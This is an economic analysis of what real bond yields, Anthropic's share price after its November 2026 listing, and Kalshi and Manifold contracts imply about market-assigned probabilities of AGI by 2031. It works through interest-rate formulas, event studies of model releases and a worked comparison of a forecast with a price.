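Here r is the real interest rate, and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ measures how much people discount the future, including the yearly chance that they die. γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them.

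With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use as the benchmark for AI that goes well, gives 31%. For AI that goes badly, a 5% yearly chance of extinction would add about five percentage points to ρ. Real rates in their historical data never went above 5%.

The rule assumes that everyone knows what growth will be. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the academic version of the post, also give a formula for uncertain growth:

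r = ρ + γg − ½γ²V

V is the variance of growth. People who don't know whether they will be rich or poor save as a precaution, which lowers the rate. For example, if γ is 2 and news about AI raises expected growth by one percentage point, that alone would raise the rate by two points. But if the news also raised the standard deviation of growth from near zero to ten points, the last term would lower the rate by two points and cancel the increase.

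Chow and colleagues acknowledge other cases in which faster growth wouldn't raise interest rates. If people care only about how much they consume compared with their neighbours, growth that makes everyone richer leaves an extra dollar as valuable as before. The same could happen if growth brings new goods that people badly want, such as a drug that adds ten healthy years of life. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. None of these exceptions affects the argument about extinction.

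### How closely yields follow expected growth

To test the theory, Chow and colleagues compared surveys of professional forecasters' ten-year expectations for growth and inflation in 89 countries with real yields, after subtracting an estimate of each government's default risk. Where forecasters expected one percentage point more GDP growth, yields on inflation-linked bonds were 0.60 points higher. In a larger sample, with real yields calculated from ordinary bonds, the difference was only 0.19 points. When they compared changes over time instead of levels, the estimates ranged from about 0.2 to 1 and averaged 0.53. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, say that the latest version of the paper, from June 2026, also finds that real rates are higher where people expect more growth and where more growth follows.

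The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect fairly well, but not its size. At a coefficient of 0.53, five extra percentage points of growth would add less than three points to real yields. Basil Halperin told Roytburg that his own rule of thumb is one for one, which would add five. Expected growth also explained little of the variation in yields, at most 27% in levels and 10% in changes. Growth expectations for ordinary economies rarely differ by more than a few points, so the data can't show what would happen to yields if investors expected 30% growth.

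The evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates is more indirect. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both results fit the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But a risk to one person's life is different from a risk to everyone's, and no study has measured how interest rates respond to the risk of extinction.

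### How much a given probability adds to a yield

The theory predicts a 31% interest rate if investors are certain of 30% growth. Most people who take AGI seriously are not certain it will happen, so the predicted effect on yields is much smaller.

Financial economists price bonds with a stochastic discount factor, which is what investors pay today for one unit of consumption in a given future state, per unit of that state's probability. A bond that pays one unit in h years costs the average of this factor over all possible states. The factor is zero if everyone is dead, or if goods are so abundant that nobody values an extra one. Suppose AGI brings about such a state with probability p before the bond matures. The bond's price is then 1 − p times what it would otherwise be, and its yield is higher by

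−ln(1 − p) / h

For p = 10%, −ln 0.9 is 0.105. Dividing by 30 years gives 0.35 percentage points a year, and dividing by 10 years gives 1.05.

| Probability that AGI makes the bond worthless before it matures | Added to a 5-year yield | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 points | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 2.1 points | 1.05 points | 0.35 points |
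| 30% | 7.1 points | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 13.9 points | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

We can infer very little about modest probabilities of AGI from thirty-year yields, because the investor's expected loss is spread over 30 years of interest. In the week to 13 November 2026, the ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.91%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). That is almost as much as a 30-year yield would rise if investors saw a 10% chance of the bond becoming worthless.

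Estimating a probability from a yield also requires knowing what the yield would be if nobody expected AGI. Thirty-year TIPS now yield about 3.2%. If they would otherwise yield 2%, the remaining 1.2 points imply a 30% chance that AGI makes them worthless within 30 years. If they would otherwise yield 1%, the implied chance is 48%. Economists can't settle a one-point disagreement about the normal level of real rates, so they can't choose between these estimates.

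Shorter bonds are a better test for AGI by 2031. *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on the German investor site aktiencheck.de, gives real yields on 23 November as 2.58% for five years, 2.78% for ten and 3.19% for thirty. If investors saw a 10% chance that bonds would become worthless in the next five years, that risk would account for 2.1 percentage points of the five-year yield, leaving less than 0.5%. That looks too low for a time when the Federal Reserve is raising rates to fight inflation, so investors probably think an outcome this extreme is less than 10% likely by 2031. But a 2% chance would add only 0.4 percentage points, and nobody knows the normal five-year yield precisely enough to detect that.

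Yields do rule out confident belief in extreme outcomes. If investors gave a 50% chance that bonds would be worthless within ten years, the ten-year yield without that fear would have to be about −4%. The lowest real yield that Chow and colleagues mention is −2.4%, on a 50-year British bond in 2021.

AGI might also arrive without making bonds worthless. Let m be the value of the bond's payment in a world with AGI, as a fraction of its value in a world without it. The yield then changes by

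−ln(1 − p + pm) / h

Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in five years, growth then jumps from 2% to 30% a year, and γ is 1. After another five years people consume 3.4 times as much as they otherwise would, so m is 0.3 and the ten-year yield rises by 0.7 percentage points. If AGI instead adds only one percentage point a year to growth, m is 0.95, and a 60% chance of AGI would raise the ten-year yield by just 0.3 points.

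Someone can therefore be fairly confident of AGI by 2031 and still accept today's yields if they expect AGI to change the economy slowly. A survey that Halperin helped run found that most groups, from ordinary people to AI researchers, expect AI to add about half a percentage point to growth, which is too small an effect to detect in bond yields. Yields also can't show whether investors expect AGI to come from scaling or from a new method, because bondholders have no reason to care which it is.

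If bond buyers expect AGI to make them poorer, m is above 1 and yields fall. With γ at 1, m is 2 if their consumption halves, and a 10% chance of that lowers the ten-year yield by almost one percentage point.

### Why real yields have risen since 2021

When Chow and colleagues first made their argument, they concluded that either AGI was probably decades away or the market was badly wrong. The ten-year real yield had risen from below −1% in March 2022 to 1.6% at the end of that year.

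Yields are now much higher. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). In November the Treasury sold ten-year TIPS at 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002, as *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports. Halperin told Roytburg that real rates have climbed three to four points since 2021. Ten-year yields have risen by about one point in the past year.

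Bond yields are still within their historical range. The ten-year yield peaked at 4.41% in January 2000, when investors were excited about the internet. Klein, who writes the financial newsletter The Overshoot, notes that real rates rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s from a level higher than today's. Investors expecting something like the dot-com boom could therefore push yields at least as high as today's.

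The rise has several possible causes besides expected AGI.

**Inflation policy.** Consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October, by the measure the Federal Reserve prefers, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen*. Almost all Federal Reserve officials think they need to raise interest rates further, according to the minutes of their October meeting, reported in another *US-Anleihen* article (2026). In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin attributed the increase in yields since the pandemic mainly to the fight against inflation. Yields have risen further since then. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise in ordinary ten-year yields between late February and September was a rise in real yields, as one would expect if the Federal Reserve were tightening policy and investors believed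 it would succeed.

**AI investment.** Technology companies' capital spending is now about 2% of GDP, and they borrow heavily to pay for it. Halperin thinks this accounts for some of the increase in rates. But their borrowing pushes up rates whether or not the investment leads to AGI, and even if bondholders think the companies are wasting the money.

**Government deficits.** In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested whether deficits or AI could explain the rise in real interest rates. They studied the short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, after removing the extra return investors demand for risk. Four estimates of this rate rose by an average of 1.16 percentage points from their lows in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025. Changes within three-day windows around 52 pieces of federal budget news added up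 to 0.23 points, about a fifth of the total, which they think is probably a generous estimate.

By contrast, the same rate fell by a total of 0.28 points around 26 releases of major AI models. It also fell around Federal Reserve meetings. Christensen and Rudebusch call the overall rise a puzzle and suggest looking for global causes, because long-run real rates appear to have risen in many countries.

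Investors could have changed their minds about AI gradually, through company results and their own use of the models, rather than on release days. But most of the rise in these estimates happened between 2021 and 2023, and few investors paid attention to AI before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Expected AGI is a more plausible cause of the rise in the past year, which this study doesn't cover. If expected AGI explained a quarter of that one-point rise, and if AGI would make bonds worthless, investors' probability of AGI within ten years would have risen by only about 2.5 percentage points.

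### How yields respond to new models

Isaiah Andrews, an economist at MIT, and Maryam Farboodi of Cornell look only at how yields change when news about AI arrives, so they don't have to decide what a normal yield is. The first version of their paper covered models released in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025 for the main models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

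If investors believed the argument of Chow and colleagues, yields should rise when a model turns out better than expected. Andrews and Farboodi found that they fell. At some maturities, the average fall from 30 trading days before the release was more than 0.1 percentage points, and yields stayed lower for at least six weeks after the release. They usually began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before it, possibly because information leaked, since some outside experts test models before the public can use them.

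Andrews and Farboodi used the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system to find out which releases were good news. The median date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell mostly around the 17 and changed little around the other 13.

Many other things move bond yields, so they used three tests to see whether chance could explain the pattern.

- In the first, they drew 5,000 sets of fake release dates, keeping the number in each year the same, and counted how often yields moved as much around the fake dates as around the real ones.
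- Another test kept the real dates but shifted the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for the possibility that one company's release prompts another's.
- The last test asked whether yields fell more around releases that moved the Metaculus date further forward.

Each p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least this strong if releases had no effect. The authors corrected the p-values for testing many bonds at once.

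| Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| Fake dates, all releases | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| Fake dates, releases that moved Metaculus earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Fake dates, releases that moved Metaculus later | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Shifted yields, all releases | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Shifted yields, releases that moved Metaculus earlier | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Size of the Metaculus change | 0.003 | 0.441 |

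The evidence is good for the shorter window and weak for the longer one. Thirty-day windows contain more unrelated news, and they overlap heavily because 16 of the 30 release dates fell in 2025. Christensen and Rudebusch criticise long windows for this reason, but they also found that yields fell in their own three-day windows. The ten-year TIPS yield dropped by an average of 0.013 percentage points a day on the 75 days around releases, or about one percentage point in total.

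Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether a few unusual dates produced the result. GPT-4, for example, came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out any one release made little difference. Yields still fell without the two or three most influential releases, but the result could lose statistical significance. For long-term bonds, the result also held when they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

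### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the falls using a model similar to the formulas above, in which one representative person prices every bond. With γ at 2, the average release would have lowered either expected growth by 0.049 points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. Greater uncertainty about growth seems to explain little of the falls.

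**Disappointed growth hopes.** Halperin prefers this reading, and told Roytburg that the pattern "would suggest that the market on average has been disappointed". But the combined effect is hard to believe. Thirty releases would together have lowered expected annual growth by 1.5 percentage points, which is most of rich countries' normal growth. Investors would also have had to be repeatedly disappointed by models that made Metaculus forecasters more optimistic.

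The release of a powerful model without a disaster could make investors less afraid of extreme outcomes. But under this explanation, the yearly probability they assign to those outcomes would have fallen by 2.9 percentage points in total, so it must have started at least that high. A probability that high would have added about three percentage points to real yields in 2022, when the ten-year real yield ended the year at only 1.6%.

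Andrews and Farboodi test this more directly by comparing ordinary Treasury bonds with TIPS that mature on the same day. An extreme outcome would make both worthless, so a change in its perceived probability should change both prices by the same percentage. But long-term ordinary bonds gained more than TIPS around releases. A lower perceived probability of an extreme outcome therefore can't be the whole explanation, and investors may also have lowered their forecasts of long-run inflation.

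Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built a model in which AGI speeds up economic growth but lowers interest rates. Shareholders get most of the gains. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds own few shares and fear for their wages, so they value safe payments more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the results, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. In the model, yields at every maturity fall slightly before AGI arrives.

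Chow and colleagues had answered a simpler form of this objection in 2023. They argued that wealthy investors influence asset prices the most and would want to save less if they expected to become much richer. They also doubted that the economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. The disagreement is now mainly about whether the people who gain from AI are the ones who determine bond prices.

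Maresca had earlier reached the opposite result in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). In that paper, each household's share of AI labour depends on how wealthy it is when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to own capital, even if it earns little at first, because it gives them a claim on future AI income. Lenders give up that claim, so they ask for more interest. Blockworks, a financial news company, compared the two papers in its newsletter and quoted one-year interest rates of 10% to 16% from the earlier one. Whether expected AGI raises or lowers interest rates in Maresca's models thus depends on how people share in the gains.

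**Saving by the rich.** Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, argues that good news about AI can lower bond yields without anyone becoming poorer. Wealthy households save a larger share of what they have, so if the news makes them richer, they save more and put some of it into safe bonds, which lowers yields.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that investors expect AI to increase tax revenue, which would make the US government more likely to repay its debts. If so, the cost of insuring against a US default should fall when yields do. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern of this kind in the cost of five-year default insurance, although five-year bond yields did fall.

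None of these explains why yields fall on good news but don't rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases weren't really bad. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 points around the 17 good releases and 0.5 points around the other 13.

Daniel Björkegren built on an early version of Andrews and Farboodi's work by comparing closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell around closed releases, as in the original study, but rose around open ones.

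Unequal gains could explain this, because a closed model makes money mainly for its owner, while an open one lets many companies compete and passes more of the benefit to customers and workers, including bondholders. But fear could also explain the rise, since nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models had open weights, to their own sample. Yields still fell around the releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier, though the evidence was weaker.

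If the gains from AI are unequal enough, expecting AGI lowers yields, so low yields are no longer evidence that investors doubt it. The calculation from −ln(1 − p)/h would still hold for extinction, which makes a bond worthless to rich and poor alike. For an AGI that people survive, an economist has to decide who would gain from it before using yields to estimate how likely investors think it is.

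## Share prices, prediction markets and how to compare them with a forecast

To get a probability of AGI from share prices or prediction markets, a forecaster has to add assumptions that largely determine the result. Shares in AI companies seem to be a more direct measure of expected AGI than bonds, because AGI could make its developers very rich. Investors have been able to buy shares in a leading developer since Anthropic's listing in November 2026. Prediction exchanges also sell contracts that mention AGI by name.

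### Why a share price doesn't yield one probability

Suppose all of a company's shares would be worth X in total if AGI arrives by some date, and Y if it doesn't. If investors value a dollar equally in both cases, the company's market value V is pX + (1 − p)Y, where p is the probability of AGI. Rearranging gives

p = (V − Y) / (X − Y)

Only V is public. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each on 19 November, and they closed the first day up 17%, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The table shows the probability that this value implies for different guesses at X and Y.

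| Value without AGI (Y) | X = $3 trillion | X = $5 trillion | X = $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| $1 trillion | 38% | 19% | 8% |
| $1.5 trillion | 17% | 7% | 3% |

None of these guesses is absurd. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion in September, so $1 trillion is about 15 times its sales. Investors might pay that much for such a fast-growing company without considering AGI at all. The formula also works if AGI would hurt the company. For example, if Y is $2 trillion and X is $1 trillion, the same market value implies a 25% chance.

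The price has also moved too much to reflect a steady belief about AGI. Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week of the listing and were about 45% above that price by 4 December, according to two December Fortune articles. With Y at $1 trillion and X at $5 trillion, the implied probability would have risen from under 13% to 29% in less than two weeks.

Economists face the same difficulty when they ask whether AI shares are overpriced. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, split a share price into a bubble and a fundamental value, which is what the company's future cash is worth today. The fundamental value has to be estimated with a model, so a price above the estimate could reflect a bubble, a bet on AGI, or an error or omission in the model. Wang and Chen find solid revenue behind the largest suppliers of AI infrastructure and weaker support for many application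 companies and start-ups.

### Why AGI might not raise AI shares

Basil Halperin told Roytburg that stocks "are a giant pain in the butt because they reflect many different things". One of them is competition. If OpenAI and Anthropic both reach AGI, they may undercut each other until most of the gains go to customers. Halperin compares the two companies to Uber and Lyft, which earn money but are less profitable than Google or Apple.

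Higher interest rates could also cancel the effect of higher profits on share prices. A company that pays its owners D a year, growing at a rate g, is worth D / (r − g) if investors discount future money at a rate r. With payments of $100 billion, growth of 3% and a discount rate of 8%, it is worth $2 trillion. If AGI doubles the payments but raises the discount rate to 13%, it is still worth $2 trillion. Comparing AI shares with other shares partly solves this problem, since higher rates lower the value of both, but it doesn't help with the other problems.

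Governments could take much of the profit from AGI by taxing or nationalising the company that built it, and shares would be worth nothing if AGI killed everyone. Investors have already faced a milder political risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes how a contract tracking Anthropic's expected value at listing fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion when the US government named the company a "supply chain risk" in early 2026. The contract recovered within a day or two as traders dismissed the threat, but a government would have far more reason to act against the owner of an AGI.

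The market's response to Astra shows that a rise in one share is weak evidence about AGI. On the first trading day after Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%, while his own company, Nvidia, fell 2%. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that the winners were the companies that depend most on OpenAI, which had just regained the lead from its rivals. That explanation would hold equally well if AGI were decades away, because it concerns which developer is ahead.

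AI shares then fell sharply in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks* (2026) attributes the November drop to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

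Those worries are about when the companies will earn back their money. They matter for AGI only indirectly, because a shortage of finance or data centres would slow training. On the day of the November sell-off, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled, and several forecasters brought forward their dates for advanced AI that month. Someone who relied on share prices would have moved their date later.

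### What AI investment implies about growth

A company's spending may be more informative than its share price, because managers who build too many data centres can bankrupt the company. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, ask how productive AI would have to be to justify the present spending.

Wachter and Wachter start with Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which together invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced worn-out equipment, and a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies owned about $620 billion of it. Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' total investment from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, including an estimated $1,090 billion for 2027. In their model, the amount of equipment a company wants rises in proportion to its productivity. Spending on this scale breaks even only if productivity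 in the AI sector has risen by a factor of about 2.7.

The AI sector is still small, so a jump of that size adds only about 5% to GDP by 2030. To allow for further breakthroughs, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability in the model | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
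| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two, which they call the singularity | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Wachter and Wachter assumed the probabilities in this table rather than deriving them from the investment data. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a jump occurs. The paper is therefore not evidence that companies see a 25% chance of a singularity. The data support only the first jump, and a company could expect that jump while thinking AGI was 30 years away.

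The first jump is only what managers appear to believe, and Wachter and Wachter point out that they could be wrong, as managers were about fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Each company may also be investing as if it will win most of the market. If five companies each build enough to serve 40% of it, together they build twice what customers need. To test this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation as though each company would be the only survivor. The required rise in productivity still ranges from twofold for Amazon to sixfold for Oracle, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the spending. But this calculation still assumes that the managers' hopes are correct.

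Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the chance of a jump in AI productivity in each year after 2030. In May 2026 the S&P 500 paid dividends of 1.06% of its price. They assume that investors want a real return of about 8%, made up of 2.7% on long-term inflation-protected bonds and 5% for the risk of holding shares. Dividends would then have to grow by about 7% a year to supply the rest. A jump raises AI productivity by 169%, so a yearly probability of 4% gives average growth of about 7%.

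That 4% probability depends heavily on the assumptions. If investors want an extra return of only 4% for holding shares, and ordinary progress accounts for two percentage points of dividend growth, the probability falls to about 2%. A jump in the model is also much less than AGI, because it makes the AI sector 2.7 times as productive but leaves the rest of the economy unchanged.

### Contracts that mention AGI

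Kalshi, a US exchange, sells contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 73 cents looks like a probability of 73%. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a page on a crypto wallet's site that offers Kalshi's AGI contracts, gives the rules and the prices in June 2026:

- before 1 January 2029: 64%
- before 1 January 2030: 71%
- before 1 January 2031: 73%

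These numbers are far above most forecasts of AGI because the contracts pay when any company, public or private, officially announces that it has achieved AGI. The rules don't define AGI or require the announcement to be true. At least two of the listed news organisations must cover the announcement. The company must say explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, so "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" doesn't count.

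A forecaster can separate the two events with

P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement, given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement, given no AGI)

Suppose a company that built AGI would have a 90% chance of announcing it in time. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving, a price of 73% implies a 72% chance that some company would falsely announce AGI if it didn't arrive. If AGI has a 50% chance, that figure falls to 56%. Both figures are plausible with so many companies looking for customers and investors, so the price is compatible with very different probabilities of AGI.

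On a strict reading, none of the declarations of 2026 meets these rules. Huang said "I think we've achieved AGI" in March in reply to a podcaster's hypothetical question, and in September he credited another company's model. OpenAI's Greg Brockman stated only a personal belief. Kalshi does read its rules strictly. The Paypers' *Kalshi builds internal AI agent for its contracts* describes a contract on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros", which Kalshi resolved as no because the executive said "Warner Brothers".

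The declarations should still have made a qualifying announcement more likely, because they show that executives are willing to make statements that almost qualify. That would justify a higher price even if Astra had been no better than the previous model.

Little money goes into contracts on AGI. Kalshi's customers traded nearly $18 billion in May 2026, but mainly because of sport. Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets, recorded 504 traders and $78,000 for a similar contract at the rival exchange Polymarket, on whether OpenAI will announce AGI by the end of 2026. That averages about $155 per trader, which is less than an afternoon's research would cost.

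Long deadlines discourage trading too. If safe investments pay 4% a year and the exchange pays no interest on stakes, a dollar due in January 2031 was worth 84 cents in June 2026. Buying "yes" at 73 cents made sense only for someone who put the probability above 87%, and buying "no" at 27 cents only for someone who put it below 68%. Anyone in between would have expected to earn more from safe investments, so the price could have been far from these people's average opinion without any of them trading to correct it. Kalshi also bars anyone with inside information from trading, which excludes many of the people who know most about the leading models.

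Unlike any share or bond, the question *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?* on Manifold, where people bet play money, is about the method itself. But whoever settles it has to decide whether a transformer with a new kind of memory is still a large language model, and traders have to predict that decision as well as what happens with the technology. The question is also much easier to settle as "yes" than as "no", since a failure by 2031 wouldn't show that language models can never reach AGI. Its price can't be compared with a forecast for 2031 unless the trader adds a date.

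### How to compare a forecast with a price

A forecaster might give AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, with 20 of those percentage points coming from scaling alone on the broad reading, and want to know whether Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion contradicts that forecast.

The price and the forecast must first refer to the same event and date. Kalshi's 73% can't be used here because it is the price of a contract on an announcement. Anthropic's shareholders gain from AGI whether it comes from scaling or from a new method, so the relevant forecast is the 30% for any route. Shares also have no deadline, so Y, the value without AGI by 2031, must include whatever investors would still pay then for the chance of AGI later. The forecaster settles on $1 trillion for Y.

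The next question is how AGI would affect growth and profits. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the survey that Halperin helped to run, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. That is a higher bar than AGI as defined here, because it includes robots. The economists gave it a 14% chance. If it happened, they expected growth of 3.3% a year from 2025 to 2029, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast, and the AI experts expected 3.7%. So the scenario adds about one percentage point to annual growth.

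If growth is one percentage point higher for five years, the economy ends up about 5% larger, which is $1.6 trillion a year in a $32 trillion economy. If AI developers keep a quarter of that as profit and Anthropic gets 30% of their profit, Anthropic would earn an extra $120 billion a year. At 20 times profit, this is worth $2.4 trillion at the end of 2031, or about $2 trillion today after discounting at the real yield on five-year government bonds. X is therefore about $3 trillion, and the formula gives (1.75 − 1) / (3 − 1), or 37.5%.

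That is a risk-neutral probability, meaning one that comes straight from a price and mixes what investors believe with how much they value money in each outcome. Let m be the value of an extra dollar in a world with AGI, relative to its value in a world without it. The conversion is simplest in odds, p / (1 − p):

personal odds = risk-neutral odds / m

If people are 5% richer with AGI and γ, the measure of how fast extra money loses value, is 2, then m is 1 / 1.05², or 0.91. Dividing the risk-neutral odds of 0.6 by m gives personal odds of 0.66, or a probability of 40%. The adjustment is small because the survey's growth effect is small. It could also lower the probability. If the investors who set the price expect to lose their jobs to AGI, as in one of Maresca's models, m might be 2, and the probability would be 23%.

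Wachter and Wachter illustrate how large the adjustment could become. With risk aversion of 3, the prospect of further AI booms adds only 0.03 percentage points to the extra return investors demand on shares if AI remains 8% of the economy. If AI becomes nearly the whole economy, that prospect adds more than three points. Shares then pay best when everyone is already rich, so investors will pay less for them than the odds of a boom alone would justify.

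The forecaster must also allow for outcomes in which money is worth little. Suppose 6 of the 30 percentage points are for outcomes in which AGI leads to extinction, or to such abundance that nobody needs investments. Shares and bonds both lose their value in these outcomes. The bond yield used for discounting already reflects that risk, so these outcomes cancel out and the share price gives no information about them. The forecaster should therefore compare the market's 40% with the probability of AGI within the remaining 94% of outcomes, which is 24 / 94, or 26%.

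Nationalisation should instead be included in X, because shareholders who lose a company still want money. If a government would seize Anthropic without compensation in a quarter of the AGI worlds where money keeps its value, X falls from $3 trillion to $2.25 trillion, and the probability that matches the price rises from 40% to 62%.

The last step is to ask whether traders would have corrected the price if it were wrong. They may not have, because betting against a boom is risky even for someone who has spotted one correctly. On the forecaster's numbers, Anthropic was worth about $1.47 trillion on its first day, 16% less than the market value. To profit from this, the forecaster could have sold borrowed shares at the closing price of about $97, planning to buy them back later for less. By 4 December the shares cost about $120, which would have meant a 24% loss. The lender could then demand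 more collateral or ask for the shares back, so the forecaster could be right about 2031 and still have to close the trade in the third week. Wang and Chen describe this as a standard limit to arbitrage, and add that sharp rises in an industry's shares have made crashes more likely without reliably lowering average returns.

So the price doesn't contradict the forecast. The gap between 26% and 40% is small compared with the errors in X and Y, and changing one assumption can have a larger effect. If AGI added ten points to annual growth instead of one, and Anthropic kept the same share of the gains, the economy would be 60% larger after five years, X would be about $26 trillion and m would be 0.39. The same market value would then imply only a 7% chance of AGI. A forecaster who gave that kind of AGI a 24% chance, in addition to the 6% for worlds where money is worthless, should expect Anthropic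 to be worth around $4 trillion, and would have to explain why investors valued it at so much less.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they expect different rates of AI progress. Similarly, the forecaster and an investor could agree on when AGI will arrive and still differ by trillions of dollars on what Anthropic is worth, because they expect AGI to have different effects.

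### How far to defer to the market

The case for deferring to market prices starts from incentives. Investors have more to lose than commentators if they are wrong about 2031, and those who keep losing money end up with less influence over prices. Thousands of professionals study AI companies, and share prices reflect what they know, including facts they would never publish. Anyone who thinks investors have overlooked AGI should be able to say how they would profit from the mistake and, if the trade is hard, why. If it is easy, it is strange that no large fund has made it.

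Halperin's own view is close to what he infers from market prices. He told Roytburg that he expects the next five years to resemble "the dot-com boom, but twice as fast and twice as hard", without a singularity.

The argument against relying on market prices is that they can reflect only what traders have thought about and are paid to correct. An analyst earns a bonus for predicting Anthropic's revenue next year, but very few people earn anything for working out whether real interest rates in the 2030s should be two points higher. A fund manager who bets on those rates may lose clients long before the bet pays off. Nobody could collect on a bet on extinction, so an adviser has no financial incentive to find out whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

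Markets have been slow to price unfamiliar risks before. US share prices reached a record in February 2020, when the coronavirus had already spread to several countries. That risk was easier to price than AGI, because people already knew what a pandemic was and could count the infections.

The price also depends on how much money informed traders have. In a simple model where everyone bets in proportion to their wealth, the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth. Suppose people who have studied AGI closely hold 2% of the money and give it a 50% chance, while everyone else acts as though the chance were 1%. The price then implies a chance of about 2%, and a forecaster who adopts that figure is mostly deferring to people who have never considered the question.

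The objection applies to some prices more than others. Traders have strong reasons to predict next year's chip sales accurately, because they can profit from being right and will soon learn whether they were. A forecaster who expects a very different figure should hesitate. On AGI by 2031, the market deserves less weight than its size suggests. It is mainly useful for testing forecasts of extreme and imminent growth, which would change profits and interest rates by far more than the uncertainty in X and Y.

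Prices don't directly measure the chance that scaling alone will produce AGI. If the forecaster looked at prices and raised the chance of AGI by any route from 30% to 33%, the chance for scaling alone would rise from 20% to 22% only if they had a separate reason to keep it at two-thirds of the total. AI share prices and the chance for scaling alone could even move in opposite directions. If a laboratory announced a new learning method that let models improve at a job over years, AI shares would probably jump, and the chance that scaling alone would produce the first AGI would fall.
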